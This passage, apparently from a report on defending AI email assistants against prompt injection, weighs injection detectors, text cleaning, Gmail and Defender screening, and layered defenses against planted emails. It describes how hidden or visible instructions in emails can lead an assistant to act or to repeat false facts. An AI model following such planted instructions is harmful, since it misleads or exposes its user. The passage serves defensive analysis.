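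Planted emails are presumably much rarer than one in ten. If one email in 10,000 is planted and the detector wrongly flags 4.4% of the rest, it raises about 440 false alarms for every planted email, and its F1 is about 0.4%. The user would notice the effect on her answers, because if an assistant retrieves five genuine emails and each has a 4.4% chance of removal, about one search in five loses at least one.

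The false-alarm rate could be higher for email than for product descriptions, which contain few instructions. Colleagues often ask each other to forward a file, reply by Friday or follow a link. A detector has to distinguish these requests from an attacker's, which can be written in the same style. Training the detector on genuine workplace email would help, and so would giving it the user's request.

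The detector may also miss new attacks. Yin and colleagues trained and tested it on the same seven attacks, using different customer queries. Results from the unmodified version suggest how detection can fail on unfamiliar attacks. That version caught about 92% of the override instructions with no false alarms, but almost none of the text from CORE-reason and CORE-review, the two attacks that worked best in the full pipeline.

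Cleaning the text before indexing causes fewer false alarms, because the software removes only the suspicious parts. Guo and Wei tested this on web pages. Removing hidden text cut average attack success from 24.9% to 13.1%. Removing invisible characters and replacing look-alike ones cut the average only to 21.3%, but it cut the success of attacks that used invisible characters from 23.2% to 7.8%. With these measures and a rule requiring the model to cite a source for every sentence, success fell to 4.7%.

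Together, the two kinds of cleaning reduced the share of questions the system could answer by only about two percentage points, and removing hidden text added only about 3% to response time. But cleaning can't remove visible instructions like those in EchoLeak's email, and such instructions caused about half of the attacks that still succeeded.

### What Google and Microsoft screen for

According to Google's page for administrators, Gemini checks emails and documents for threats before using them. If a message being summarized contains a malicious prompt, Gemini leaves that message out and tells the user that it excluded some content. The page doesn't describe a setting that excludes outside senders. According to Google's page for users, Gemini sometimes uses none of the content, so a single planted email could leave someone without a summary.

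Google (2025) says Gmail automatically blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. That figure mostly covers ordinary threats, so it doesn't show how many planted emails get through.

In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that Defender for Office 365, its email security service, would detect emails with injected instructions and quarantine them before delivery. The check is on by default for organisations with the more expensive licences. Administrators can report false alarms and allow exceptions. The preview began that month, and Microsoft (2026) later moved the general release from September to early October. Neither notice includes a detection or false-alarm rate.

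An email in quarantine can't enter the context for any request, including a summary of the whole inbox. But a check at delivery can't take the user's later question into account, and it doesn't catch planted emails that arrived before it was switched on. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) therefore describes both this check and the external-email setting as useful.

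The same article warns that shared mailboxes, such as a sales department's common address, often receive outside mail. It recommends licensing them for the new check because Copilot can read any shared mailbox the user has permission to open. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot's index doesn't include shared mailboxes, so Copilot may reach them in some other way.

### Can retrieval be the main safeguard?

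There is a strong case that no change to retrieval can keep planted emails out. A search engine is meant to return text that fits the question, and an attacker can write text that fits. Rules based on the sender avoid this problem, but they fail when the attacker controls a trusted account, and many companies can't ignore outside mail. Screening depends on recognising attacks, and attacks change. Writing about indirect prompt injection as a whole, Google says it isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

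Small reductions in the retrieval rate also matter less as the number of searches grows. Suppose a protection halves the rate from 2% to 1% per search. Over 50 independent searches, the chance that the assistant reads the planted email at least once falls from 64% to 39%. Over 250 searches, it falls only from 99% to 92%. Even a tenfold reduction, to 0.2%, leaves a 39% chance over 250 searches.

Changes to retrieval can be combined with other defenses. Suppose a rule on senders cuts the retrieval rate for planted emails from 2% to 0.5%, and limits on what the assistant may do without approval cut the attack's success rate once the assistant reads the email from 20% to 2%. Together, they reduce attack success per search from 0.4% to 0.01%. The sender rule alone would reduce it to 0.1%, and the limits alone to 0.04%.

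The benefits multiply like this only if the two protections fail in different cases. An email from a colleague's hijacked account would get past the sender rule, and the user might also be quicker to approve an action that a colleague seems to have requested.

Some attacks don't need the assistant to take any action. If a planted email misstates how many weeks of parental leave an employee can take, the assistant may repeat the wrong number. A rule that requires approval before the assistant sends mail or opens a link would not prevent this, but keeping the email out of the context would.
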